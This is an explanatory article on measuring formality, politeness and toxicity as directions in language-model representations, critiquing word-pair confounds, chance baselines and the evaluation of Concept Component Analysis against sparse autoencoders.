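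The formality pairs in the two older lists began as paraphrases, so they are closer in meaning, but several match only in some sentences. A *winner* is a *recipient* only if there is a prize, and someone can *test* a claim without *verifying* it. *Breathing problems* and *respiratory problems* mean the same thing, but *respiratory* can't replace *breathing* when it is a verb. The strangest entry is *Jesus*, which is listed as the formal counterpart of *my gosh* although, as an exclamation, it is if anything ruder. In most text *Jesus* is a name, so its vector probably reflects religious writing more than its use as an exclamation.

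The labels also overlap. *Help* and *assist* are a complexity pair in the 2023 paper and a formality pair in the 2026 one. Park and colleagues list *bad* to *terrible* as a change in frequency, while Erk and Apidianaki list *terrible* to *disastrous* as a change in formality, though the two changes look much alike.

### Lists that share an endpoint

The six lists from 2026 do not give six independent measurements. Two have a toxic side and three have a polite side. "Rude" and "impolite" name the same quality, so the rude/polite and polite/impolite lists measure one contrast in opposite directions. The printed example for each of these two lists contains "shut up".

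Sharing a side can make two directions look related when they are not. Suppose the average vectors for toxic, neutral and polite words are t, n and p. Suppose also that each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the other two, so that the model has no special link between any of them. The directions from toxic to neutral and from toxic to polite then have the dot product

(n − t) · (p − t) = n·p − n·t − t·p + t·t = 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1

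Each direction has length √2, so their cosine is 1 ÷ (√2 × √2) = 0.5. This value comes entirely from subtracting the same toxic words twice, but it would look like a strong relationship, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine near 0. Comparing a politeness direction with a toxicity direction therefore requires word lists that have no words in common.

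### What else differs between the two sides

Odd pairs do less damage than differences that run through a whole list. Four kinds matter most for formality, politeness and toxicity.

**Frequency and length** are the hardest to separate from formality, because formal English words tend to be rarer and longer. Early programs for detecting formality relied on these clues, along with prefixes and suffixes such as *intra-* and *-ation*. In all five pairs on Erk and Apidianaki's list, the formal word has more letters and is almost certainly rarer. Their direction is therefore likely to include some rarity, like the invented direction in the previous section that gave *ocelot* a high score.

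The list of seven is better balanced here, apparently by luck. *Yes* and *father* are probably more common in print than *yeah* and *dad*, and the formal side has fewer letters in five of the seven pairs. But five of the casual entries are phrases, while every formal entry is a single word. The direction could partly reflect the difference between phrases and single words, or the presence of small words such as *my*, *a* and *of*, depending on how the researcher combines the vectors of the words in a phrase.

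**Part of speech** differs between the two words in *breathing* / *respiratory* and in *sorry* / *shut-up*. If one side of a list has more verbs than the other, the direction will partly reflect that grammatical difference.

The main problem with the toxicity pairs is that nearly all of them also differ in sentiment, since the toxic word is negative and the polite word is positive or neutral. *Idiot* / *friend*, for example, would fit just as well in another of the 23 lists, which contrasts friendly words with hostile ones.

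Words with several senses are a problem for any method that gives each word a single vector. *Test*, for example, can be a noun or a verb, while *verify* is only a verb. Running a word through a model by itself does not solve this, because without a sentence there is little to indicate which sense is meant.

### Comparing with frequency alone

The simplest control for frequency is a baseline that doesn't use the model. The researcher counts how often each word occurs in a large collection of text, treats the rarer word in each pair as the more formal one, and checks how often this agrees with human ratings. If a direction agrees with the ratings no more often than this baseline does, it gives no evidence that the model represents formality.

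For formality, Erk and Apidianaki's frequency baseline ordered 63% of word pairs correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. Directions built from their five pairs ordered 64% to 73% correctly, depending on the model. At the lower end of that range, the direction is barely more accurate than the frequency baseline.

Frequency predicts complexity even better. In the 2023 paper, the frequency baseline picked the more complex of two words or phrases 83% of the time, and the best direction did so 89% of the time. But frequency and formality are different qualities. On pairs of whole sentences in the same paper, choosing the sentence with rarer words as the more formal one was right only 41% of the time, worse than guessing.

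A direction that beats the baseline could still reflect mostly word frequency and only a little formality. A stronger test would use only new pairs in which both words are equally common.

### Shuffled pairs

Researchers often take parallel differences as a sign that a list of word pairs captures a real quality. For example, if *assist* − *help* and *father* − *dad* point the same way, the model seems to encode formality consistently. *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) showed that differences can also be parallel for a less interesting reason.

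They used a standard collection of 40 relations, such as country and capital, with up to 50 word pairs each. The embedding was the Google News one that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used to study gender stereotypes. For each relation, they computed the average cosine between the pairs' difference vectors. They then shuffled the pairs, so that *France* might go with *Beijing* and *China* with *Ottawa*, and computed it again. Their consistency score is the chance that two true differences are more parallel than two shuffled ones. A score of 0.5 means that the true differences are no more likely to be parallel than the shuffled ones.

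| Type of relation | Average cosine, true pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical endings (*album*, *albums*) | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.85 |
| Word formation (*able*, *unable*) | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.68 |
| Facts about the world (*France*, *Paris*) | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.56 |
| Word meanings (synonyms, antonyms) | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.54 |

Shuffling hardly mattered for facts about the world. Countries lie in one region of the space and capitals in another, so an arrow from any country to any capital points roughly the same way. Pairing unrelated words from mismatched categories gave an even higher average cosine of 0.26.

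Formality and politeness pairs most resemble the synonyms and antonyms in the last row, which did worst. That comparison is a little unfair, because nobody had sorted those pairs so that the formal word always came second. The bigger limitation is that shuffling tests whether a model links *help* specifically to *assist*, while a formality direction only needs formal words to lie on one side and casual words on the other. Shuffling also cannot reveal whether the words on one side of the list are also rarer or more negative, because the average difference is the same however the researcher pairs the words.

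### Random pairs and random lists

Another control applies the same measurement to word lists that nobody chose for their meaning. Antoniak and Mimno built each list from a random word and its four nearest neighbours in the embedding. They then ranked the whole vocabulary along the direction between two lists and measured how far apart the lists' average ranks were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some artificial pairs scored 1, including *mile*, *miles*, *yards*, *yard* and *feet* against *example*, *instance*, *purposes*, *explanation* and *shorthand*. A published pair of female and male lists scored lower, at 0.91. A high score therefore shows that two lists differ in something, but not that they differ in only one quality, or in a quality of interest.

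In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) averaged concept directions from Park and colleagues' word pairs and compared them with a null model, which shows what a measurement looks like when the effect in question is absent. Their null model consisted of the differences between the two tokens' unembedding vectors in each of 1,000 random pairs.

Across the vocabulary, unembedding vectors vary a lot along some axes and little along others. Acharya and colleagues gave each difference a score, which is positive if the difference lies mostly along the high-variance axes and negative if it lies mostly along the low-variance ones. In four models with about 0.5 to 2 billion parameters, the random pairs averaged about −0.10 and the concept directions about +0.07. The gap was statistically significant in every model (p < 0.0001).

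This is good evidence that carefully chosen pairs share something that random pairs lack, but much weaker evidence that they share only one thing. Random pairs share nothing, so a list of pairs that differ only in frequency might also beat them. Frequency is a plausible explanation here because earlier work that Acharya and colleagues cite often links the axes with unusually high variance to how common a token is. A stricter null model for formality would use neutral pairs with the same gap in frequency and length as the formality pairs, such as *cat* and *ocelot*. None of the word pairs in the study concerns politeness or toxicity.

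The result also depends on which vectors the researcher subtracts. When Acharya and colleagues used activations instead of unembedding vectors, the concept directions had negative scores in all 17 models they tested, averaging −0.28. They suspected that subtraction itself might cause this, because the vectors for any two words have a lot in common, much of it along the high-variance axes, and subtracting one from the other removes it. They repeated the analysis with sparse autoencoder features and with probes, neither of which involves subtracting paired words, and again got negative scores. The probes failed in one model, Gemma-2-9B, where they were at chance for 25 of the 27 concepts. So subtraction is probably not the whole explanation, but researchers who find a pattern in difference vectors have to consider it.

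### Held-out pairs

An average always resembles the things that went into it, even if they are unrelated. Fournier and colleagues worked out by how much. If a list has n differences, all scaled to length one, and the average cosine between two of them is c, then the average cosine between the list's direction and its own members is

√( 1/n + (n − 1)/n × c )

For 50 completely unrelated differences, c is 0 and the formula gives an average cosine of about 0.14 between the differences and their own average. The value is higher for shorter lists, at 0.38 for seven unrelated differences and 0.45 for five. A researcher who judged the older formality lists this way could see a fairly strong direction where there was none.

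The remedy is to compute the direction from some of the pairs and test it on the others, as Park and colleagues did. If the pairs' differences were unrelated, the difference for a left-out pair would have a cosine near zero with that direction. Erk and Apidianaki describe a version of this test for choosing words, which they credit to Lucy and colleagues (2022). They leave out each word in turn, and a good word should still fall on its own side of the direction computed from the rest.

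Held-out words matter even more when a researcher trains a direction on labels instead of averaging. Erk and Apidianaki fitted directions to human ratings of objects, such as animals rated by size. The fit was perfect every time, even after they scrambled the ratings. Most of their categories had about 50 objects, while the vectors had at least 300 coordinates, so some direction could match any set of ratings. A probe trained on 50 word pairs in a model with thousands of coordinates could likewise fit any set of labels. Liu and colleagues held out 30% of the data in one check of their probes, but that check covered the 27 older concepts and not the new politeness and toxicity lists.

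Testing a direction on held-out word pairs does not reveal a second difference that every pair shares. If the formal word is also the rarer one in every pair, including those held out, a direction that tracks only rarity will pass the test.

### The same word in two contexts

Using the same word on both sides of the comparison avoids the problems of frequency, length and spelling. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) collected sentences in which words such as *fire* and *sick* occur either literally or as slang. *Sick* in "I think I better go home before I'm sick" is the same token as in a sentence that praises a car, so a model needs context to distinguish the two uses. They also shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times to estimate how much agreement between languages would arise by chance.

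The two uses of *sick* in this control differ in meaning (ill or excellent) and in sentiment, whereas *help* and *assist* are different words with the same meaning. The surrounding words may matter too, because a sentence with one slang expression often contains other casual wording, and the activation at *sick* can reflect earlier words. A formality direction that worked on both kinds of data would be more convincing than one that worked on either alone, since the two have different flaws.

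### When averaging makes up for imperfect pairs

The usual defence of imperfect pairs is that their individual flaws, such as whatever *winner* / *recipient* brings in about prizes, largely cancel in the average. To see how far this works, split each pair's difference into three parts:

difference = target quality + extras shared by the whole list + extras peculiar to this pair

If the unintended differences specific to each word pair are independent and point in random directions, averaging over n pairs shrinks them in proportion to 1/√n, but it does not shrink unintended differences that all the pairs share.

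For illustration, let the target quality have length 1 and each pair's peculiar extras have length 3, so that any single pair is mostly noise. The table gives the approximate cosine between the averaged direction and the true one, first with no shared extra and then with a shared extra of length 0.5 (the lengths are invented, and all the parts are perpendicular):

| Number of pairs | No shared extra | With a shared extra |
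|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

With five or seven pairs, the main problem is noise, and adding more pairs helps a lot. With 50, most of the remaining error comes from the extra quality that the pairs share, and adding more pairs of the same kind would not bring the cosine above 0.89. Using many pairs is therefore a reasonable defence against the odd meanings in a long list, but not against the rarity of formal words or the negativity of toxic ones.

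A plain average can also fail if pairs that differ in many ways, such as *sorry* / *shut-up*, have much longer difference vectors than pairs that differ in only one, and so dominate the result. Nguyen and Leng's scaling prevents this.

When word pairs share an unintended difference, the remedy, as in the *ocelot* example, is to add pairs in which that difference is reversed. Such pairs are not hard to find for formality. In *noggin* / *head*, for instance, the casual word is rarer and longer. Toxicity is harder, because the researcher would need polite expressions that are negative and rude ones that are positive. English has plenty of both, such as "I'm afraid this isn't good enough" and "bloody brilliant, you old bastard", but they are mostly phrases and sentences rather than single words.

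## What did the 2026 test with politeness and toxicity pairs find?

The six lists of politeness, toxicity and formality pairs come from a test that Liu and colleagues published in January 2026. It evaluated Concept Component Analysis (ConCA), a method for splitting a model's activations into separate concepts. On average, ConCA's features matched the outputs of word-pair probes more closely than the features of ordinary sparse autoencoders did. But the published results don't include separate scores for politeness, toxicity and formality, so they are weak evidence about how models represent any of the three.

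### The theorem

ConCA is based on a theorem about what a model learns by predicting the next token. Liu and colleagues assume that hidden concepts, such as topic, tense and sentiment, give rise to every text. Each concept has a fixed set of possible values (formal or casual, for example), and together the concepts influence both the text so far and the next token. To predict that token well, a model has to work out which concepts are likely given the text. Under three conditions, the model's last activation is then approximately

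activation ≈ A × [log p(z₁ | text), …, log p(zₖ | text)] + b

Here z₁ to zₖ are the concepts, and p(z₁ | text) is the probability of a value of the first concept given the text so far. The list in brackets has one entry for every value of every concept. The table of weights A and the vector b are the same for every text. Each number in the activation is therefore a weighted sum of log-probabilities, plus a constant.

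For example, suppose that log p(formal) is −0.1 and log p(polite) is −0.7, and that an activation has only two numbers, their sum (−0.8) and their difference (0.6). Neither number alone represents formality, but adding the two and halving the result gives log p(formal), −0.1. ConCA tries to recover such values without knowing the mixing weights in advance.

The derivation starts with the log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities. The model computes this log ratio from its activation and the two tokens' unembedding vectors. If hidden concepts generate the text, the log ratio can also be written in terms of the concepts' probabilities. Setting the two expressions equal for many tokens gives linear equations, and solving them for the activation gives the formula.

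An earlier theorem in *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) has a similar formula but uses the log-probability of every *combination* of concept values. Fifty concepts with two values each have only 100 values but about 10¹⁵ combinations. Combinations are also harder to use, because the probability that a text is formal is the sum of the probabilities of all the combinations that include formality, and in general no weighted sum of their log-probabilities gives the log of that total. The 2026 theorem avoids this problem but needs stronger assumptions about the text.

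### The three conditions

The *diversity* condition requires enough tokens whose unembedding vectors differ in independent directions. If an activation has m numbers, m + 1 such tokens are needed for the equations to have a single solution. Vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, so this condition is probably easy to meet. Liu and colleagues searched the vocabularies of three models from Pythia, a family of open research models, and found sets of tokens whose vector differences covered nearly every dimension.

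The *informational sufficiency* condition requires the text to leave almost no doubt about the concepts. Conditional entropy, written H(z | text), measures this doubt and must approach zero. For a concept with two values, 0 bits means certainty and 1 bit means both values are equally likely.

To check this condition, the researchers trained probes on 70% of the word pairs for each of the 27 standard concepts from Park and colleagues' work. They then measured the entropy of the probes' predictions. It was typically 0.1–0.3 bits in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters, and mostly below 0.15 bits in the models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion. (A probe that is always 98% sure has an entropy of about 0.14 bits.)

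This check measures only the probes' confidence, so a probe that is confidently wrong also gets an entropy near zero. It uses isolated words and considers one concept at a time, whereas the theorem is about all the concepts behind a text together. It also leaves out politeness and toxicity, where doubt is more likely. For instance, a reader may not be able to tell from the words "you old bastard" whether the speaker is a friend.

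The proof also uses low entropy to split the probability of a combination into separate probabilities for each concept. Liu and colleagues argue that this split is accurate for likely combinations, but it can be very inaccurate for unlikely ones. Suppose a text is casual and blunt with probability 0.99 and formal and polite with probability 0.01, and that mixed combinations practically never occur. Formality and politeness then each have a probability of 0.01. Multiplying these gives 0.0001 for "formal and polite", which is a hundred times too low. Errors in small probabilities matter because the formula uses logs, and in this example the error grows as the text becomes clearer. Concepts that tend to occur together, as formality and politeness do, are most prone to this problem.

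The *regularity* condition requires the probabilities of the concepts to change very little from one token to another. This change, measured by total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities), has to shrink faster than 1 ÷ |log(1 − e^(−H))| as the entropy H approaches zero. Liu and colleagues defend this condition by arguing that a single token usually relates to only a few concepts. But researchers choose word pairs like *idiot* and *friend* because each word is strong evidence about a concept. In the 2025 version, Liu and colleagues required regularity only for the tokens used in the equations, which is easier to satisfy. The appendices to the ConCA paper report tests of the other two conditions but not this one.

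### Learning to undo the mixture

Nobody knows the weights in A for a real model, or the full list of concepts. Many different combinations of weights and concepts would fit the same activations equally well, especially if there are more concepts than numbers in an activation. ConCA narrows the options by assuming that only a few concepts are present in any one text. It learns two linear maps:

features = R( W₁ × activation + b₁ )

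rebuilt activation = W₂ × features + b₂

R is a normalisation step, meant to prevent overfitting. Training minimises

(rebuilding error)² + α × size of g(features)

where α sets the strength of the sparsity penalty and g is a function that behaves roughly like the exponential.

This is close to an ordinary sparse autoencoder, with two main changes. Many sparse autoencoders set negative features to zero, and ConCA leaves that step out. ConCA also applies the penalty to g(features) instead of to the features themselves. The reason for the second change is that the features are supposed to be logs of probabilities:

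| Probability of a concept | Its log | Exponential of the log |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.001 |

A sparsity penalty pushes numbers towards zero. But a log-probability of zero means the concept is certainly present, so penalising the log-probabilities directly would penalise absent concepts the most. The exponential turns them back into probabilities, where zero means the concept is absent.

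The true exponential can produce enormous values and make training unstable. The researchers therefore tried three substitutes, SoftPlus, SELU and ELU, and mostly used SoftPlus, which is log(1 + eˣ). It is almost equal to eˣ when x is very negative but grows much more slowly when x is large.

The argument about the exponential is sensible, but it may not explain ConCA's results. In tests on the smallest Pythia model, varying the penalty's strength, α, from 0.1 down to 0.00005 hardly changed how well the features matched the probes. The standard forms of SELU and ELU level off at a negative number instead of zero when x is very negative. Unless the researchers shifted them, a penalty on their size would not favour absent concepts, yet SELU and ELU did about as well as SoftPlus with one type of normalisation. The true exponential, with activations limited to a range where it was stable, scored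 slightly lower than SoftPlus without limits (about 0.70 against 0.73).

The best version of ConCA uses layer normalisation, which rescales each text's set of features to a common average and spread. This step is not linear, although the theorem describes a linear mixture. It also tends to make some features positive, which the log of a probability can't be. So the features are at best shifted and rescaled versions of log-probabilities.

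### How the test scores a method

The researchers can't observe the true probabilities of the concepts, so they use probes trained on word pairs as the answer key. The test has five steps:

1. For each concept, train a probe to tell the two sides of its word pairs apart from their activations.
2. Run the same words through ConCA or a sparse autoencoder, and take the exponential of each of the 32,768 features.
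3. Compute the Pearson correlation between the probe's output and every feature. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.
4. Assign one feature to each concept with the Hungarian method, which finds the assignment with the highest total correlation when no feature may be used twice.
5. Average the correlations of the assigned features.

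The fourth step can match a concept to a feature that tracks another concept more closely. Suppose feature 1 correlates at 0.9 with formality and 0.8 with politeness, while feature 2 correlates at 0.85 with formality and 0.3 with politeness. Matching feature 1 to formality and feature 2 to politeness would give a total of 1.2. The Hungarian method instead chooses the reverse, which gives a total of 1.65. Politeness then gets a good score of 0.8 from a feature that correlates even more strongly with formality.

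The answer key also inherits the flaws of the word pairs, so a feature for negative sentiment could get a high score for toxicity.

### Results on the 27 standard concepts

Ten of the 27 standard concepts are verb forms (*accept*, *accepts*) and four are translations. The rest include plurals, gender, capital cities, and common and uncommon synonyms. Most have 50 word pairs, but the number ranges from four for *he* / *his* to 228 for German and Spanish words.

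Liu and colleagues trained every method on the last activations for the first 200 million tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They compared ConCA with three types of sparse autoencoder. A top-k autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest features for each activation. A batch-top-k one applies a similar limit across a batch of activations, so that some can use more than others. A p-annealing one changes its sparsity penalty gradually during training. The table gives the mean correlation for each method:

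| Method | Pythia-70M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConCA, layer normalisation | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ConCA, group normalisation | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| ConCA, batch normalisation | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| p-annealing autoencoder | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Top-k autoencoder | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
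| Batch-top-k autoencoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

On Pythia-2.8B, the largest model in the test, the best version of ConCA scored 0.807, compared with 0.761 for the p-annealing autoencoder and 0.707 for the top-k autoencoder. The ordering was similar in Gemma and Qwen, newer models from Google and Alibaba. Results varied very little between training runs, so randomness in training is unlikely to explain ConCA's lead.

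The choice of normalisation mattered about as much as the choice between ConCA and a sparse autoencoder. With batch normalisation, ConCA only roughly matched the p-annealing autoencoder, even though this version is based on the same theorem as the other two ConCA versions. Adding layer normalisation to an ordinary sparse autoencoder would help show how much of ConCA's lead comes from the theory.

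The researchers ran two other kinds of test:

- They replaced 10,000 of Pythia-70M's last activations with rebuilt ones and checked whether the model still predicted the same tokens. ConCA with batch normalisation preserved the predictions best overall. This suggests that the features together keep most of what the model needs, but not that any single feature affects the output.
- They trained classifiers on the features for 113 tasks, with between 4 and 128 examples each. ConCA often did better than the autoencoders, but the differences were not statistically significant. It had a clearer advantage on eight further datasets where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance because they had been translated.

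### How much of the score could be luck?

An average correlation of 0.81 sounds high, but the test picks the best match from 32,768 features. With so many to choose from, some feature will correlate with a probe by chance. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, studied this type of score using artificial features, so that they knew the right answer. When the features had nothing to do with the concepts, they found that the score was on the order of

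√( 2 × log(number of features) ÷ number of examples )

For 32,768 features, and counting each word as one example, this gives:

| Word pairs | Words | Rough score by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 228 (German / Spanish) | 456 | 0.21 |
| 50 (most concepts) | 100 | 0.46 |
| 25 (small / big) | 50 | 0.64 |
| 4 (*he* / *his*) | 8 | formula gives more than 1 |

These figures assume that each correlation covers only that concept's own words, which is the most natural reading of the unclear published description. They also assume that all the features are independent and vary from word to word, so the real chance levels are probably lower.

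Chance correlations may also differ between methods. A top-k autoencoder sets all but 32 features to zero for each word, and a feature that is zero for nearly every word is unlikely to have a high correlation. ConCA has no such step, so more of its features can match by chance. This could account for part of its lead.

The problem looks real in the single-concept scores that Liu and colleagues published in 2025 for four sparse autoencoders. On Pythia-2.8B, *he* / *his* scored between 0.91 and 0.995, but with only eight words, a near-perfect match is easy to find by chance. *Small* / *big* scored between 0.35 and 0.60, below the rough chance level in the table.

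Joshi and colleagues also found that highly correlated concepts can inflate the score, bringing it close to 1 even if every feature mixes several of them. Politeness, formality and toxicity overlap, so a high score on all three could come from features that don't separate them.

Comparing ConCA only with sparse autoencoders does not solve this, because they may not be a strong baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, these nearly matched fully trained autoencoders on several standard measures, including how easily the features could be interpreted (0.87 against 0.90) and how well single features predicted known concepts (0.69 against 0.72). ConCA needs a similar comparison, in which random features go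 through the same matching procedure.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four mainly recovered the most common ones. Insults and slurs make up a small share of most training text, so an autoencoder could reconstruct activations well and still miss the features that represent them.

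### The 23 added concepts

Liu and colleagues repeated the test on the three Pythia models with their 23 added concepts, including the six about toxicity, politeness or formality. ConCA again had higher average correlations than the sparse autoencoders. The gap was largest in the smallest model, and the version of ConCA with layer normalisation was the most consistent across model sizes. The p-annealing autoencoder improved as the models grew, but its correlations remained lower than ConCA's.

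The paper shows these results only in a chart of averages for each method and model, and gives no figures in the text. It does not report separate scores for toxicity, politeness, rudeness, respect or formality, or a combined score for the six lists.

An average over 23 concepts can hide poor results on six of them. If the six social concepts scored 0.50 and the other 17 scored 0.85, the average would be about 0.76, the same as if every concept scored 0.76. The method would do badly on politeness and toxicity in the first case, perhaps no better than chance, and fairly well in the second.

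The test therefore compares extraction methods on small models. It does not show that politeness or toxicity has its own direction in any of them. It also does not show that a model relies on such a direction when it writes, because nobody changed a politeness or toxicity feature and checked how the text changed.

### What per-concept results would add

We would need separate scores to tell whether the method works for social concepts at all. The 2025 scores suggest that an average is a poor guide to any one concept. The p-annealing autoencoder averaged 0.76 on Pythia-2.8B, but its scores ranged from 0.46 for things and their parts to 0.98 for *he* / *his*. Common and uncommon synonyms, the standard concept most like formality, scored 0.57, so formality might also score below average. Toxicity might score higher, because negative sentiment makes the two sides easier to tell apart.

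The best method also varied by concept. Liu and colleagues' new "structured" autoencoder scored higher on average than the top-k autoencoder, 0.77 to 0.71. But on comparative adjectives such as *bad* / *worse*, the top-k autoencoder scored higher, 0.85 to 0.76. ConCA's lead across 23 concepts might likewise not hold for politeness.

It would also help to know which features the Hungarian method chose. Since the rude/polite and polite/impolite lists mirror each other, a good method should assign them features that also mirror each other. If the two features were largely unrelated, they would more likely reflect the particular words in each list. Testing the chosen features on ordinary sentences would help too, since a politeness feature should respond to a polite request that contains none of the listed words.

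To find out whether the qualities are separate, the researchers would need to test every feature against every concept. The politeness feature should correlate strongly with the politeness probe and much less with the formality and toxicity probes. If it correlated about equally with all three, it could represent general pleasantness.

In 2025, Liu and colleagues made this kind of comparison for the 27 standard concepts, using the model's own activations instead of learned features. They compared each concept's average word-pair difference with the weights of every concept's probe, and found that the probes aligned mainly with the differences for their own concepts. This still held when they used half of the word pairs for the differences and the other half for the probes. They also ran the comparison with shuffled labels to estimate how much alignment to expect by chance. The same comparison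 for the six social lists would give direct evidence about whether politeness, formality and toxicity have separate directions, provided that the lists shared no words.

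## How well do models represent formality?

Simple methods recover formality fairly well. A direction built from seven word pairs has identified the more formal of two sentences with up to 87% accuracy, and the more formal of two words or phrases with up to 81%. Researchers have also made a model write more casually in nine languages by changing its activations. However, these results come from different models and methods, and none of the studies tests whether the direction in single words is the same one that changes what a model writes.

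### Ranking words and sentences with seven pairs

The first direct test is in *Representation of Lexical Stylistic Features in Language Models' Embedding Space*. The researchers used the direction from their seven formality pairs to decide which of two texts with similar meanings is more formal. They scored each word by its cosine similarity with the direction, then scored each text by the mean or maximum of its word scores. They shuffled the order of the two texts, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

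The short texts were 367 pairs of words and phrases, such as *can* and *are allowed to*, from Pavlick and Nenkova's paraphrase data. The long ones were 541 pairs of sentences from GYAFC, a dataset that Rao and Tetreault (2018) built from Yahoo Answers. In one pair, the formal sentence is "I am impatiently waiting to ask my husband" and the casual one is "Can't wait to ask my husband!!"

The study compared two static embeddings (fixed word vectors), GloVe and fastText, with seven contextual models from the BERT and RoBERTa families. For each contextual model, the researchers tried every layer by itself and also averages of all layers up to a given depth. They chose the best setting on separate validation pairs. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each method got right:

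| Method | Words and phrases, mean | Words and phrases, maximum | Sentences, mean | Sentences, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | 61.0 | 57.2 | 41.4 | 42.5 |
| GloVe | 76.8 | 76.0 | 82.8 | 63.4 |
| Best single contextual layer | 68.7 | 71.7 | 82.4 | 73.6 |
| Best average of contextual layers | 67.6 | 71.7 | 86.7 | 71.7 |

GloVe, the older and simpler system, did best on words and phrases. With 367 test pairs, the standard error is a little over 2 percentage points, so its 8-point lead over the best single layer (with the mean) is probably real. But not all static embeddings do this well. With the mean, fastText scored only 61.6% on words and phrases, about the same as frequency, and 45.1% on sentences.

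Averaging layers 0 to 23 of RoBERTa-large gave the best result on sentences. GloVe, which cannot take context into account, scored only 4 points lower, so most of the difference in formality between these sentence pairs seems to lie in word choice, which a sum over fixed vectors can capture. The contextual models varied a lot. The best single layer of XLM-RoBERTa-base, a multilingual model, got 56.4% of the sentence pairs right, not far above chance.

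The best layer was also deeper for sentences than for words and phrases. On words and phrases, every contextual model did best at layer 0, 1 or 2. Layer 0 is the starting list of numbers that the model looks up before it processes any context, so these early layers are the ones that most resemble a static embedding. On sentences, the best single layer was RoBERTa-large's twelfth. This fits the distinction between formality as a fixed property of a word and formality as a property of the situation, though the two datasets also differ in topic and source.

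### Why contextual models did worse on single words

The researchers suggest two reasons. One is that a lone word or phrase is unnatural input for a model trained on running text. The other is **anisotropy**, which means the activations point in similar directions.

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured anisotropy as the average cosine between randomly chosen words in different contexts. An average near 0 means the directions are well spread, and an average near 1 means that nearly all the words point the same way. The meaning of any given cosine depends on this average. If a word's activations in two different sentences have a cosine of 0.95, but random words have an average cosine of 0.99, the word is less similar to itself across contexts than random words are to each other, even though 0.95 alone would suggest that context hardly matters.

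A few coordinates can cause most of this similarity, because the cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate. In *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), Timkey and van Schijndel computed these terms separately and found that a small number of coordinates, which they call "rogue dimensions", dominate the total. Suppose two unrelated words have the activations (50, 1, 0) and (50, 0, 1). Their cosine is 2,500 ÷ 2,501, or about 0.9996, but it would be 0 without the first coordinate.

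Rogue coordinates are large for every word, so subtracting one word in a pair from the other should cancel most of their value. But with only seven pairs, some variation in these coordinates is likely to remain in the formality direction, and it can outweigh the smaller coordinates that track formality.

To test this explanation, the 2023 researchers tried three corrections. *Standardisation* puts every coordinate on the same scale:

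new value = (old value − average for that coordinate) ÷ standard deviation for that coordinate

*All-but-the-top* subtracts the average vector and removes the directions along which the vectors vary most. The *rank-based* method replaces each value with its rank among the coordinates of the same vector, so that a value of 50 counts only as the largest. The table shows what each correction did to the best single-layer result:

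| Correction | Words and phrases, mean | Words and phrases, maximum | Sentences, mean | Sentences, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7 | 71.7 | 82.4 | 73.6 |
| Standardisation | 74.1 | 80.9 | 80.6 | 81.7 |
| All-but-the-top | 76.6 | 78.2 | 76.7 | 80.8 |
| Rank-based | 70.8 | 70.3 | 81.7 | 76.0 |

Standardisation recovered much of the loss on words and phrases. With the mean, contextual models came within 3 points of GloVe, and with the maximum they passed it, 80.9% to 76.0%. The paper says that static embeddings still perform better on short formality texts after correction, but its figures support this only for the mean.

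Standardisation reduced the best sentence accuracy, obtained from averaged layers, from 86.7% to 79.9%. But it helped more often than it hurt. Across all models and layers, it raised accuracy by about 5 to 7 points on words and phrases and by 5 to 11 points on sentences.

Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about anisotropy. First, the researchers computed the averages and standard deviations from only the 14 words and phrases in the seven pairs, which is very little data for vectors with hundreds of coordinates. Second, they corrected the contextual models but not GloVe. All-but-the-top was originally a method for static embeddings, so correcting GloVe might have improved its results too.

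A smaller average cosine is also not enough to show that a correction works. *IsoScore* (2021) points out that subtracting the average vector brings the average cosine close to zero however unevenly the points are spread. The gain in accuracy on formality is better evidence, because it doesn't follow automatically from the correction.

### Adding human ratings

Erk and Apidianaki used more natural input, sentences from a large web corpus that contained each word. They ran these sentences through BERT-large and RoBERTa-large and averaged each word's activations over its sentences. They then derived a direction from their five formality pairs and measured how often it ranked two words by formality in the same order as human raters did. For this test they used 1,274 words on which the raters largely agreed.

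GloVe again did best, so the unnaturalness of single words probably doesn't fully explain the contextual models' poor results. The comparison isn't decisive, because Erk and Apidianaki averaged the top four layers, and they acknowledge that other layers might do better. The 2023 results suggest that the formality of single words is easiest to read in layers near the bottom.

Their main question was whether human ratings could improve a direction made from word pairs. They looked for a direction f such that, for every rated word,

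w · f ≈ c × rating + b

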